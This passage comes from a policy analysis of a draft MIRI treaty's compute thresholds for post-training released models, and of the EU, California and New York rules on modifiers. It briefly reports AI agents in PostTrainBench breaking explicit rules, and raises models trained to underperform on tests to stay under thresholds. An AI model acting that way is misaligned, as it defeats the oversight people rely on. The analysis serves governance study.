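Scher and colleagues work out how long 16 H100s would take to reach two of the three thresholds: 7.3 days for $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years for $10^{24}$. They give no figure for $10^{23}$, but it follows from the same assumptions, which are 8-bit arithmetic and half of peak speed. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 peaks at about $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, so the cluster performs

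$$16 \times 0.5 \times 1.98 \times 10^{15} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{16}$$

operations per second. It reaches $10^{23}$ after 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days. (The draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so a developer can't lower the total by using less precise numbers.)

That is close to the fastest anyone could do it. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic". The same job would take six months with 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. Nine H200s, the most that the new memory limit allows, would take 130 days at the faster rate. RL is slower still. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run would take almost nine months on 16 chips of the same speed. Sixteen H100s have enough memory for DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights at one byte each, but not for everything else that full retraining requires, so the owner would probably have to train an adapter.

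At the rate in the draft, $10^{23}$ FLOP takes about 28,000 chip-hours, which would cost $56,000 to $84,000 at $2 to $3 per chip-hour. MIRI puts the cost of $10^{24}$ FLOP at around a million dollars, which implies about $100,000 for a tenth as much. But renting chips from a cloud company wouldn't avoid monitoring, because the company's whole cluster would be monitored no matter how few chips one customer used. Someone who wanted to avoid monitoring would have to own the chips or find the owner of a small cluster willing to rent them out. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. That is too much for nearly all hobbyists, but many companies could afford it. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to what a well-funded university lab has.

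Such a run would still be illegal, since the owner would break the reporting rule after a week and the ban after ten weeks or more. But the draft relies on monitoring large clusters to catch illegal training, and this run doesn't use one. Training a new model up to the $10^{24}$ limit would take the same chips two years. MIRI thinks someone might notice that, and few people would attempt it anyway. So the draft mostly prevents the owner of a single small cluster from doing a large new run, but not a large post-training run. Even the ban on large new runs might not stop a very well-funded group. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its researchers' conference papers describes simulations in which such a group passes every existing or proposed threshold using only hardware below the monitoring limits.

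To close the gap by monitoring smaller clusters, the draft would have to lower its cluster limit from 16 H100s to 1.6, so that $10^{23}$ FLOP would also take two years. Scher and colleagues mention 8 as a possible revision, which would lengthen the run to 146 days. Going much further would require a different kind of treaty, one that tracks almost every AI chip in the world individually. Raising the post-training limit to $10^{24}$ FLOP would also remove the mismatch, but it would allow the large modifications that the limit is meant to prevent.

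The gap would be wider at first. Article V gives governments 120 days to start monitoring every cluster above the limit, but the more detailed timetable in an appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s. A cluster of 100 H100s performs $10^{23}$ FLOP in less than 12 days.

### What the limits would have caught

The ban would have affected few of the known post-training runs. The table uses the estimates given above.

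| Run | Estimated FLOP | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent's ten-hour job on one chip | $10^{19}$ | No report |
| Distilling R1 into a model with 32 billion weights | $2 \times 10^{21}$ | No report |
| R1 | Up to $3 \times 10^{22}$ | Probably report and approval |
| R1-Zero, counted by tokens | Up to $6 \times 10^{22}$ | Probably report and approval |
| R1-Zero, counted by chip-hours at half of peak speed | $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ | Ban |
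| Continued pre-training of Kimi K2.5 on a trillion tokens | $2 \times 10^{23}$ | Ban |

R1-Zero is hard to classify because one estimate of its training compute is above the ban's threshold and the other is below it. The draft defines FLOP by the operations actually performed, so the estimate based on tokens fits that definition better. By that estimate, DeepSeek could lawfully have repeated the whole run with the inspectors' approval.

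For a model the size of Kimi K2.5, the ban would begin at about 520 billion tokens of ordinary training. Cursor has not published how many tokens it used to train Composer 2, so its run could be above or below that threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning by a law firm or a hospital uses far fewer tokens than the threshold.

The approval rule at $10^{22}$ FLOP would limit post-training more than the ban. Inspectors could refuse a run like R1-Zero even though it is below the ban's limit. But the rule depends on developers applying for approval, and 16 chips can pass the threshold in a week of training.

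### Many small runs

The draft sets its limits per run, and it has no rule for when one run ends and the next begins, or for adding up the compute from all the runs a model has been through. A developer could therefore train a released model in three successive runs of $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP each, for a total of $2.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP of post-training, without exceeding the limit in any run.

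At this size the gap doesn't matter much, because each run needs approval. Inspectors would see the code and data, recognize the sequence, and could stop it. Runs of $9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP are more of a problem because nobody has to report them, and twelve in a row add up to more than $10^{23}$. Each would take under a week on 16 H100s.

A tribunal could reasonably treat all twelve stages as a single run if one developer had planned them together. The draft's definition covers any "computational process" that optimizes a model, and it explicitly includes large searches over training settings, in which a developer trains many versions of a model to find the best settings. If those attempts can form one run, so can twelve stages of the same project. Article VIII also restricts research on training methods designed to evade the thresholds, although it is doubtful whether stopping and restarting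 a run is a training method. The rules against combining chips or rotating them between sites apply to hardware, so they don't determine whether the stages count as one run.

The broad reading works poorly when the developers are strangers. People who work with open-weight models routinely download a model that someone else has fine-tuned, train it further and publish the result. After twelve such steps, the model might have had more than $10^{23}$ FLOP of post-training in total, though nobody planned it and each developer did only a small part. It would be hard to describe this as a single process, and it is unclear whom a government would punish.

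A treaty could limit the total post-training that a model has had since the agreement began. Each developer would then have to know how much post-training all the earlier ones did. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, explains that regulators might count only pre-training because many downstream developers repeatedly fine-tune the same model, which makes it impractical to keep the total up to date. A published model could carry a record of its past training, but anyone could delete or falsify the record. A cumulative limit would work best for companies that already report their training runs.

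The draft has a similar gap for new models. A developer might pre-train one with $9.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and then post-train it with $9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Each stage is within its own limit, but the total exceeds $10^{24}$, and the draft has no rule for whether to count them together. It is also unclear whether the post-training limit should apply to this model. Scher and colleagues say in their notes that they intend it for models that existed before the agreement, but the article itself covers any post-training run.

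### Merged adapters

Splitting the work in parallel raises a harder question than splitting it in sequence. Several groups could each train an adapter on the same released model, on their own chips, and then add all the adapters to the base weights:

$$W' = W + \gamma_1 B_1 A_1 + \gamma_2 B_2 A_2 + \dots$$

If 20 groups each used $9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, the merged model would contain the results of $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP of training, and no group would have had to report anything. Merging takes almost no compute.

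Merging adapters changes the model's weights, but simple addition doesn't optimize anything, so on a literal reading it isn't a training run. It might become one if the developer tested many ways of weighting the adapters and kept the best, because the definition covers "search" as well as learning. The hardware rules might also apply. Chips count as one cluster if someone has networked them to perform workloads together. Groups that exchange results throughout training would probably meet that test, but groups that train separately and combine their adapters only at the end probably wouldn't.

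Merging adapters is less useful than the sum of their training suggests. Adapters trained separately can interfere with each other, and 20 adapters trained on similar problems are not equivalent to one adapter trained 20 times as long. Merging works better for combining different skills in one model than for greatly improving a single skill. It is a gap in the treaty text, but probably a less serious one than unreported training runs done one after another.

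### Generated answers

The draft lists reinforcement learning as a kind of training run, so the compute a model uses to generate answers during that training presumably counts too. Including it adds only about a third to the total.

Distillation is less clear. Read literally, the definition leaves out generating the teacher's answers, because that step doesn't optimize any model's parameters. The draft does list data generation among the methods for creating advanced models, but that list isn't connected to the FLOP count. The EU's AI Act is more explicit. As *Training Compute Thresholds* notes, one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) includes synthetic data generation in the compute used for training.

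The choice can decide whether a project needs approval. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on generated text and reports all the computing time used, including development runs. The project used 16,044 hours on H100 chips, including 10,804 for generation and 4,936 for training. The paper assumes 20% of peak speed for the final version of the data. At that speed, the whole project used about $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, just above the draft's monitoring threshold, while training alone used $3.5 \times 10^{21}$, well below it. These were new models rather than modified ones, but the same threshold applies to both. The larger figure also combines many separate runs, so it depends on the answer to the previous problem. Neither figure includes thousands of requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ran on Google's chips.

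A developer who trains a new model from scratch on a released model's answers also avoids the post-training limit. The run counts as pre-training, so with approval it may use up to $10^{24}$ FLOP. The draft therefore allows ten times as much compute for copying a released model's abilities into a new model as for improving the released model directly. This may be deliberate, since the new model has to learn everything again within the limit, while a modified model keeps the benefit of the compute already used to train it.

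MIRI acknowledges that FLOP counting still has technical ambiguities and that the definitions need more work. Negotiators could probably fix most of these gaps with a few sentences. The exceptions are the strangers who build on each other's models and the ten-week run on 16 chips, because in both cases it is hard to find out what happened.

### Other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four deal mainly with verification and set no thresholds. Of the four that do, only the MIRI draft limits compute for post-training.

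| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | License or monitoring above (FLOP) | Further training of existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | $10^{24}$ | $10^{22}$ | Ban above $10^{23}$ |
| *A Narrow Path* | $10^{27}$ | $10^{25}$ | License for changes that increase capability |
| *Keep the Future Human* | $10^{27}$ | $10^{25}$ | No separate limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | $10^{25}$ | – | No separate limit |

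*A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a license for modifications that make a model more capable, however much compute they take. This matches the danger better than a FLOP limit does. Ten small runs that together produced a large gain would need a license, while a long run that taught a model Cantonese might not. But often the only way to find out whether a change increases capability is to make it and test the result. By then, a person who trained a released model at home already has the new weights. The rule would also cover far more people than the MIRI draft would, since ten hours of training on one chip can raise a small model's test scores.

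Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) has no special rule for released models, but its way of counting compute covers them. Aguirre adds up all the computation that went into a model, including data preparation, fine-tuning and the computation behind any earlier models whose output it was trained on. The count goes back through each of those models and stops only where a human has significantly changed the input. Splitting a training run would not lower the count, because each new version inherits the total of the last one. The compute behind merged adapters and generated answers used for training would count as well.

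A drawback of Aguirre's licensing threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP is that it also counts the base model's compute. If a released model took $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, every adapter trained on it, however small, would produce a model above the threshold. But the rule would be very lenient for a smaller model. One that took $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP could have another $6 \times 10^{24}$ of post-training before anyone needed a license, 60 times what the MIRI draft allows in a single run.

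## Which post-training counts as research?

A cap on compute only needs a maximum size for training runs, while a limit on research must define which kinds of work are forbidden, even though harmless and forbidden post-training can look the same. The MIRI draft agreement mostly restricts improvements to training methods and permits the use of existing ones. Under this rule, a hospital could adapt a chatbot to its own needs. But a student who published a better algorithm might be punished, while someone who told an AI agent to improve a model by every known method might not.

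### What the draft forbids

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. The clause that matters most for post-training covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities or dramatically reduce the compute needed. Other clauses cover better AI chips, as well as training methods that work on scattered, unmonitored chips or evade the FLOP thresholds. The article permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

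Scher and colleagues leave the details to a division of the agreement's technical body, which would classify restricted research as "controlled" or "banned". Governments would have to monitor controlled research and prevent banned research. They would also have to stop people from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing banned research. Researchers could ask the division which class their work belongs to. The head of the technical body could redraw the boundaries immediately for security reasons, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

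The draft gives no numbers for "significantly" or "dramatically", and small improvements compound. Twelve methods that each make training 10% more efficient might not look dramatic individually, but together they make it about three times as efficient, which is a year's progress at the rate Scher and colleagues assume. *Article VIII*, an earlier version of the text, had no such qualifiers. It appeared on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It restricted any improvement in the methods behind frontier models that would raise capabilities or efficiency, with no exception for applications. That version would have covered all twelve methods, but also a hospital engineer who found a slightly cheaper way to fine-tune.

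The draft's definitions count RL algorithms, data generation and other post-training techniques among the methods used to create frontier models. They leave out methods that don't change the weights, such as prompting, though these can greatly affect performance. When Rank and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 Codex Max as an agent, it scored about 20% in OpenAI's agent software and 7.7% in another program, with the same weights. The draft's notes on Article VIII say that the ban would need to cover advances in the algorithms used to run models, which seems to conflict with the definitions.

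The list of approved techniques applies only to runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP, but Article VIII sets no minimum size. A training run too small to need permission can therefore be part of unlawful research.

### Five cases

Officials could draw the line by asking whether a method is new, whether it trains general abilities, how much it raises scores on general benchmarks, or whether anyone publishes the result. Article VIII mixes these questions. It is easier to see how each one works by applying it alone to the same five cases:

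- A hospital fine-tunes a released model on its own clinical notes.
- A start-up uses standard RL to turn a released model into a coding agent.
- A student publishes an RL algorithm that needs half as much compute as existing ones, after testing it only on a small open-weight model.
- A hobbyist merges several downloaded adapters and posts the resulting model.
- A user tells an AI agent to make a model better at everything, by any known method.

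The table shows which cases would count as restricted research under each test.

| Case | New method | General abilities | Gain on general benchmarks | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | No | No | No | No |
| Start-up | No | Unclear | Possibly, if it starts from a leading model | Only if it releases the model |
| Student | Yes | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Hobbyist | No | Depends on the adapters | Rarely | Yes |
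| AI agent | No, unless it invents something | Yes | Yes, if it starts from a leading model and succeeds | Only if the user shares the result |

None of the tests would restrict the hospital, but no single test would restrict both the student and the agent. Officials could cover both by restricting any work that meets either of two tests, such as novelty or measured gain, but that might also restrict the start-up. Article VIII instead restricts only work that shows both a better method and a large effect, so it covers less than either test would alone.

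### New methods

To judge whether a method is new, an official needs the training code and a catalog of known methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 ways to check compliance with research limits. In one, inspectors, or AI systems working for them, read the code of training runs on monitored chips and look for unfamiliar methods.

Novelty is a matter of degree. A developer might change the limit on the size of each RL update, combine two approved algorithms, or apply an old algorithm to a new kind of data. The draft lets the technical body approve a set of small changes before each large run, but someone still has to decide which changes count as small.

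The test also misses large gains from familiar methods. For example, R1-Zero improved sharply at competition mathematics using an algorithm that DeepSeek had published about a year before releasing the model. The start-up and the agent both rely on publicly documented methods too.

The student's work does count as new, and it may take very little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations found in the leading open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with eight H100s or fewer. The published experiments for the transformer took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, roughly as much as four of the ten-hour jobs in PostTrainBench. These estimates leave out failed experiments, so the real totals were higher. Barnett did not study post-training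 methods but suggested that they may take less compute to develop.

The student could therefore still find a better algorithm, but the approved list would make it hard to use in a large run on monitored chips. This restriction has some value because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and researchers often have to run the large experiment to find out.

This creates a problem for Article VIII, however. An official would have to either guess whether the student's algorithm would "significantly" improve a large model or train a large model with it, which is just the kind of experiment the agreement is meant to prevent.

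### General abilities

To tell whether a run trains general abilities, an official can look at the data, the grader and the purpose of the work, then test the model on subjects outside its training. The hospital's run is easy to judge because its data are clinical notes, which are unlikely to make a model much better at mathematics or AI research.

The start-up is much harder to classify. A coding agent is a commercial product with a specific use, but programming is also a large part of AI research, and Article VIII doesn't list it as an example of a permitted application. Scher suggests that, to prevent AI that can automate research, an agreement might limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. That rule would forbid the start-up's coding agent, and probably also products like Cursor's Composer 2.

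Developers can also disguise general training as training for a narrow product. RL on thousands of varied mathematics problems could serve a tutoring company or improve a model's reasoning more broadly, and the data might look the same in both cases.

The student would probably pass this test for the wrong reason. The small model in the experiment may have learned only school arithmetic, but the algorithm would work for any task with a grader. If officials instead asked what a method *could* train, almost every training algorithm would count as general, including one that a hospital designed for its own notes.

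### Measured gains

Testing a model before and after training seems more objective. Officials would need access to the weights and a private set of tests in many subjects.

They would also have to choose a baseline for the scores. Almost any finished assistant scores far higher than its own base model, so it makes more sense to compare a model with the best ones anyone can already download. By that standard, the student, the hobbyist, and a company that distills a strong released model into a weaker one would usually be free to continue. The start-up and the agent would count only if their models outperformed the best released ones.

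But this comparison leaves out what is valuable about the student's work. Although the new algorithm produces a small model with unremarkable scores, a large lab could use it to do twice as much training on the same chips.

Here a developer would want a low benchmark score and could train the model to underperform during tests, whereas people usually cheat to raise scores. Scher points out that AI models are getting better at detecting tests, and that researchers still can't reliably predict a model's abilities from the resources that went into it. A surprising score would therefore be a reason to investigate, but not proof of a violation.

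The person who orders the training also can't always predict the gain. Rank and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same jobs three times, and its average score for function calling had a standard deviation of 41 points. Someone who asks an agent to improve a model may therefore not know whether the result will be legal until the agent has finished.

### Publication

Publication is the easiest of these tests to apply, because the evidence is a public paper, code repository or model page. But it would cover a hobbyist who publishes a merged model that adds almost nothing, and miss a company that keeps a major advance secret.

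To stop dangerous methods from spreading, officials would have to read papers before publication. Scher proposes this for organizations and researchers that are relatively likely to do restricted work, perhaps with automated screening. Reviewing everyone's papers would be much harder. *Restricting Dangerous Research*, a LessWrong post, argues that AI ideas spread so quickly and openly that nobody could inspect them all in advance without very strict laws. It cites the US government's difficulty in containing cryptography with export controls. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that American free-speech law is a further obstacle.

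The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants more publication. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's Plan A would slow research so that superintelligence arrives around 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says the plan would require data centers that train frontier models to publish the models' architectures and training methods. This is meant to speed up safety research, expose dangerous practices and make agreements easier to enforce.

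MIRI and the AI Futures Project seem to be guarding against different dangers. Openness makes it harder for one lab to pull ahead in secret. It also gives the latest methods to everyone who owns a few unmonitored chips, and MIRI's proposed halt depends on those chips remaining too weak for anyone to build anything dangerous with them.

### Keeping track of researchers

Article IX would enforce the research limits largely by monitoring people. Each country would need an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, explains the rules, punishes violations and gives people a secure way to report restricted discoveries they make by accident. The United States and China could interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in companies that used to develop AI. A researcher's own government could oversee the interviews. The earlier version in *If Anyone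 Builds It* would also have monitored researchers' whereabouts.

This might work for a small group. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. They counted 2,708 listed contributors to six leading models and allowed for companies that don't publish such lists. Perhaps only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Hugging Face alone had 8 million users in April 2025.

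If officials interviewed each person twice a year, they would have to conduct about 40 interviews per working day for 5,000 researchers and 64,000 for 8 million people.

The number of people to monitor therefore depends heavily on which post-training counts as research. If only major new methods count, officials can concentrate on a few thousand specialists, though they will miss some students. If large gains from known methods also count, officials will have to monitor nearly anyone who can use standard training software. Scher and colleagues' estimate of 5,000 fits the first rule much better than the second, but most post-training of released models uses known methods.

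Whistleblowers could help officials learn about people they aren't watching. Article X would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, void contracts that silence them, and offer them and their families asylum. Scher cites a US securities program that gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. But a whistleblower has to know about the work, and a hobbyist may have told no one, whereas a start-up has employees and a student usually has a supervisor.

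Enforcement can have an effect without catching everyone. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. Companies, universities and investors would probably obey a clear ban. If the ban were vague, some people would break it without realizing and others would abandon harmless work to be safe. Scher also warns that governments could misuse enforcement powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. In an earlier talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

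### When agents do the research

Monitoring researchers works only if people do the research. A user who asks an agent to improve a model may know nothing about training, so interviewing them would reveal little and their employment records would reveal nothing. The agent might devise a new method without the user noticing. Telling the agent to use only known methods offers some protection, but agents in PostTrainBench broke explicit rules.

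Agents can now do much of the post-training of small models by themselves, and anyone can download some of the better agents. Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, and their view that existing AI systems were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much is now out of date. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to the think tank IFP, they also claimed that these companies are close to fully automating AI research and development.

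Scher accepts that this changes the problem. Most AI research used to require both experts and compute, but once AI systems are good enough at research, it requires only compute. AI systems are also easy to copy and harder to find than people, especially when they can run on consumer hardware. But monitoring them intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than doing the same to people.

Scher's replies therefore shift the monitoring to the AI systems:

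- **Screen what they do.** Classifiers could check the text going into and out of AI systems for signs of restricted research. Many companies already screen for other prohibited uses. Users could disguise their work, though, and companies would find it hard to prove to foreign inspectors that they screen everything.
- **Limit which models chips can run.** Chips could refuse any model that isn't on an approved list. Similar controls on digital media have a poor track record.
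- **Keep research-capable models from being built or released.** This could still slow the spread of stronger models, but it comes too late for the capable agents that people have already downloaded.

The first two work only on monitored chips, and running an agent takes relatively few chips.

Reviewing the code of large training runs remains more effective, because inspectors can reject an unfamiliar algorithm whether a person or an AI system invented it. But an agent that uses only approved methods would pass the review, and one working on a small private cluster could avoid it.

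Plan A avoids some of this difficulty by limiting the speed of progress. It would prohibit a rapid takeoff driven by automated AI research but let progress continue at closer to its historical pace. Officials would have to measure how quickly AI is improving instead of deciding whether each project counts as research. Measuring progress is more practical at a few large developers than among millions of people with downloaded models.

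## What can existing law do about published weights?

Existing law does little to limit the post-training of published models. Laws in the European Union, California and New York can impose duties on someone who modifies another developer's model, but only if they use far more compute than almost anyone uses for post-training. Those duties are mostly to publish and report. US export controls exclude published weights. A license can restrict what people do with a model, but enforcing it is up to the developer, and most popular open-weight models have no such restrictions. Governments have much more power over a model whose weights only one company holds. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

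### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops the model and puts it on the European market under their own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who retrains another company's model becomes the provider of the result. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

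The threshold is relative because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. If $P$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of tokens in the original training and $D'$ the number in the modification, the standard formula gives

$$\frac{6 P D'}{6 P D} = \frac{D'}{D},$$

so the size of the model cancels out. For ordinary training, a third of the compute simply means a third as many tokens. If the base model learned from 15 trillion tokens, a modifier could train it on another 5 trillion before becoming a provider. With an adapter, which takes about two-thirds as many operations per token, the figure would be 7.5 trillion. With RL, it would be about 3.75 trillion if the compute for generating answers counts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run produced at most 210 billion tokens.

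If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of a fixed number. For most models that number is $10^{23}$ FLOP, above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose, so the threshold is about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. For models with systemic risk the number is $10^{25}$ FLOP, above which the Act presumes such risk, so the threshold is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

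Nobody needs permission to train, but a modifier who becomes a provider must document the changes, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the new training data. These duties cover only the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model counts as having it too, and its provider must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

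In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. It also acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications would currently meet the test, which it describes as "primarily forward-looking". The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

A run of this size will probably change a model significantly, but much smaller runs can too, as DeepSeek's did with about 5% of the original chip-hours. Because the one-third figure is only "indicative", the Commission could argue that a smaller run had made someone a provider. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

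The guidelines' rules for modifiers also don't count successive modifications together. Starting from a model trained with $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, three companies could each add $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ in turn. That would nearly double the total, but no company would have used more than a third of the original compute. Someone who never puts the modified model on the market usually has no duties. The Commission still applies these duties to internal use that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights, which would cover some companies but not a hobbyist.

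### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" (text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). A company that pre-trains a model with $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and then uses another $2 \times 10^{25}$ for RL therefore has a frontier model.

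The law is less clear when one company does the pre-training and another does the RL. It defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. On the most natural reading, a company that retrains someone else's model counts only its own compute. But the rule for counting compute includes the original training run without specifying who carried it out. If a court attributed that run to the modifier, anyone who fine-tuned a frontier model, even on a single chip, would become a frontier developer. This would conflict with the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies, so courts would probably reject that reading. Still, the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether they are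 covered by New York's law, which defines these terms in almost the same way.

The natural reading leaves a small gap. If one company trains a model with $9.995 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and another adds $10^{23}$, the total is just over $10^{26}$, but neither company used enough compute to be a frontier developer. The same can happen in the EU, where a modification using only 1% of the original compute could push a model over the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold for systemic risk.

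Frontier developers must publish basic information about a new or substantially modified frontier model when they release it, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments. Only these large developers face the law's penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce the penalties.

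The legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in the future and might require further legislation. The California Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It accepted public comments for the first review until June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

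New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has nearly the same definitions as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. It counts fine-tuning and RL in the same words as California's law and defines a frontier developer in the same way.

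The original version would have done more about released models. As Cooley explains, it treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, however little compute the distillation took. It also prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed both provisions. But even the original version applied only to developers that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, so it would have exempted a student who distilled a frontier model cheaply.

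The amended law is stricter than California's in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, the maximum penalty for repeat violations is $3 million, and large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there. The law exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research.

Both state laws face federal opposition. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. The Justice Department had set up an AI litigation task force in January, and the law firm Alston & Bird warned that challenges to the RAISE Act and other state laws might follow soon.

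### One run under each law

Training a base model with 40 billion active weights on about 17 trillion tokens takes $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If a company downloads the model and uses $10^{23}$ FLOP for RL, or 2.5% of the original training compute, the model can write and learn from about 310 billion tokens at 8 FLOP per weight per token. That is more than R1-Zero's maximum.

| Law | Threshold for this company (FLOP) | Result |
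|---|---|---|
| EU, if the company knows or can estimate the original compute | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ | No duties as a provider |
| EU, if it can't | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ | The company becomes a provider if it puts the model on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | No duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | $10^{26}$ | No duties |

The MIRI draft agreement is much stricter. This run is exactly at the agreement's limit for post-training, so the company would need the inspectors' approval and could not lawfully use any more compute.

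The two EU thresholds differ by a factor of 40 for the same run. The company could probably avoid the lower threshold, because the guidelines let modifiers estimate the original model's training compute from the number of weights and training tokens. The number of weights is easy to find for an open-weight model, and many developers also publish the number of tokens. The company would only have to show that the original model took at least $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train. The lower threshold is therefore most likely to matter when the original developer has published very little.

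Some of the company's $10^{23}$ FLOP may also not count. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and it is unclear whether generating answers during RL qualifies. Excluding that compute would reduce the total to $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which wouldn't change any result in the table.

The run would have to be more than 13 times as large to cross the EU's main threshold. A run that large would take about two years and eight months on 16 H100s, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. Reaching California's threshold on the same hardware would take 200 years. So in practice these laws apply to companies with large clusters, not to people with small ones, who are the hardest cases for a treaty.

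### Who should have the duties?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways to deal with risky modifications, focusing on the EU and the UK. Its definition of a downstream developer is broader than the one used so far, as it also includes people who build software around a model without changing its weights.

The most direct option is to regulate those who modify the models. A government could require them to test modified models for new dangerous abilities and to report risks and incidents. But modifiers range from individuals to large corporations and are spread across the world. Many know too little about the base model to judge what their changes might do. Rules for all of them would also burden a lot of harmless work, so regulators would need criteria for identifying the few who could raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

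Alternatively, governments could make the original developers responsible for reducing the risks from later modifications, for example by building in safeguards or limiting which changes customers can make. There are far fewer of these companies, and they have more money and expertise. However, they can't foresee every modification, and they might restrict harmless ones to be safe. If someone removed the safeguards, the regulator might have no power over that person.

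The third option is to pass no new rules for modifiers. Governments would instead publish voluntary guidance and clarify how tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages, applies to modifiers. This keeps regulation narrow but may not be enough.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance, along with duties for original developers to reduce the risks from later modifications. They would add targeted rules for modifiers only where modifiers could still raise risks to unacceptable levels.

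Existing laws divide responsibility in a similar way. Under California's law, "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify. A large company that releases a frontier model's weights must therefore consider what others might do with them when it assesses catastrophic risks. The European Commission makes the modifier responsible for changes above the one-third threshold because it believes the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect a model's systemic risk.

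Regulating the original developers is much less useful once a model's weights are public, because the developers no longer control the copies. Tort law also works poorly against the most serious risks, because a victim would have to find out who modified the model, and a hobbyist could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe. For models that people have already downloaded, most of the remaining options involve regulating the people who modify them.

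A government could also prohibit modifications for a specific harmful purpose. Williams and colleagues mention Britain's 2025 Crime and Policing Bill, which includes a new offense for AI models optimized to produce child sexual abuse material. Such an offense depends on what the model is for, so it can apply to a published model that someone has retrained on a single chip. A similar offense for making a model generally more capable is harder to write, because that kind of training has many legitimate uses and nothing about the resulting model would show that its maker had done anything wrong.

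### Export controls

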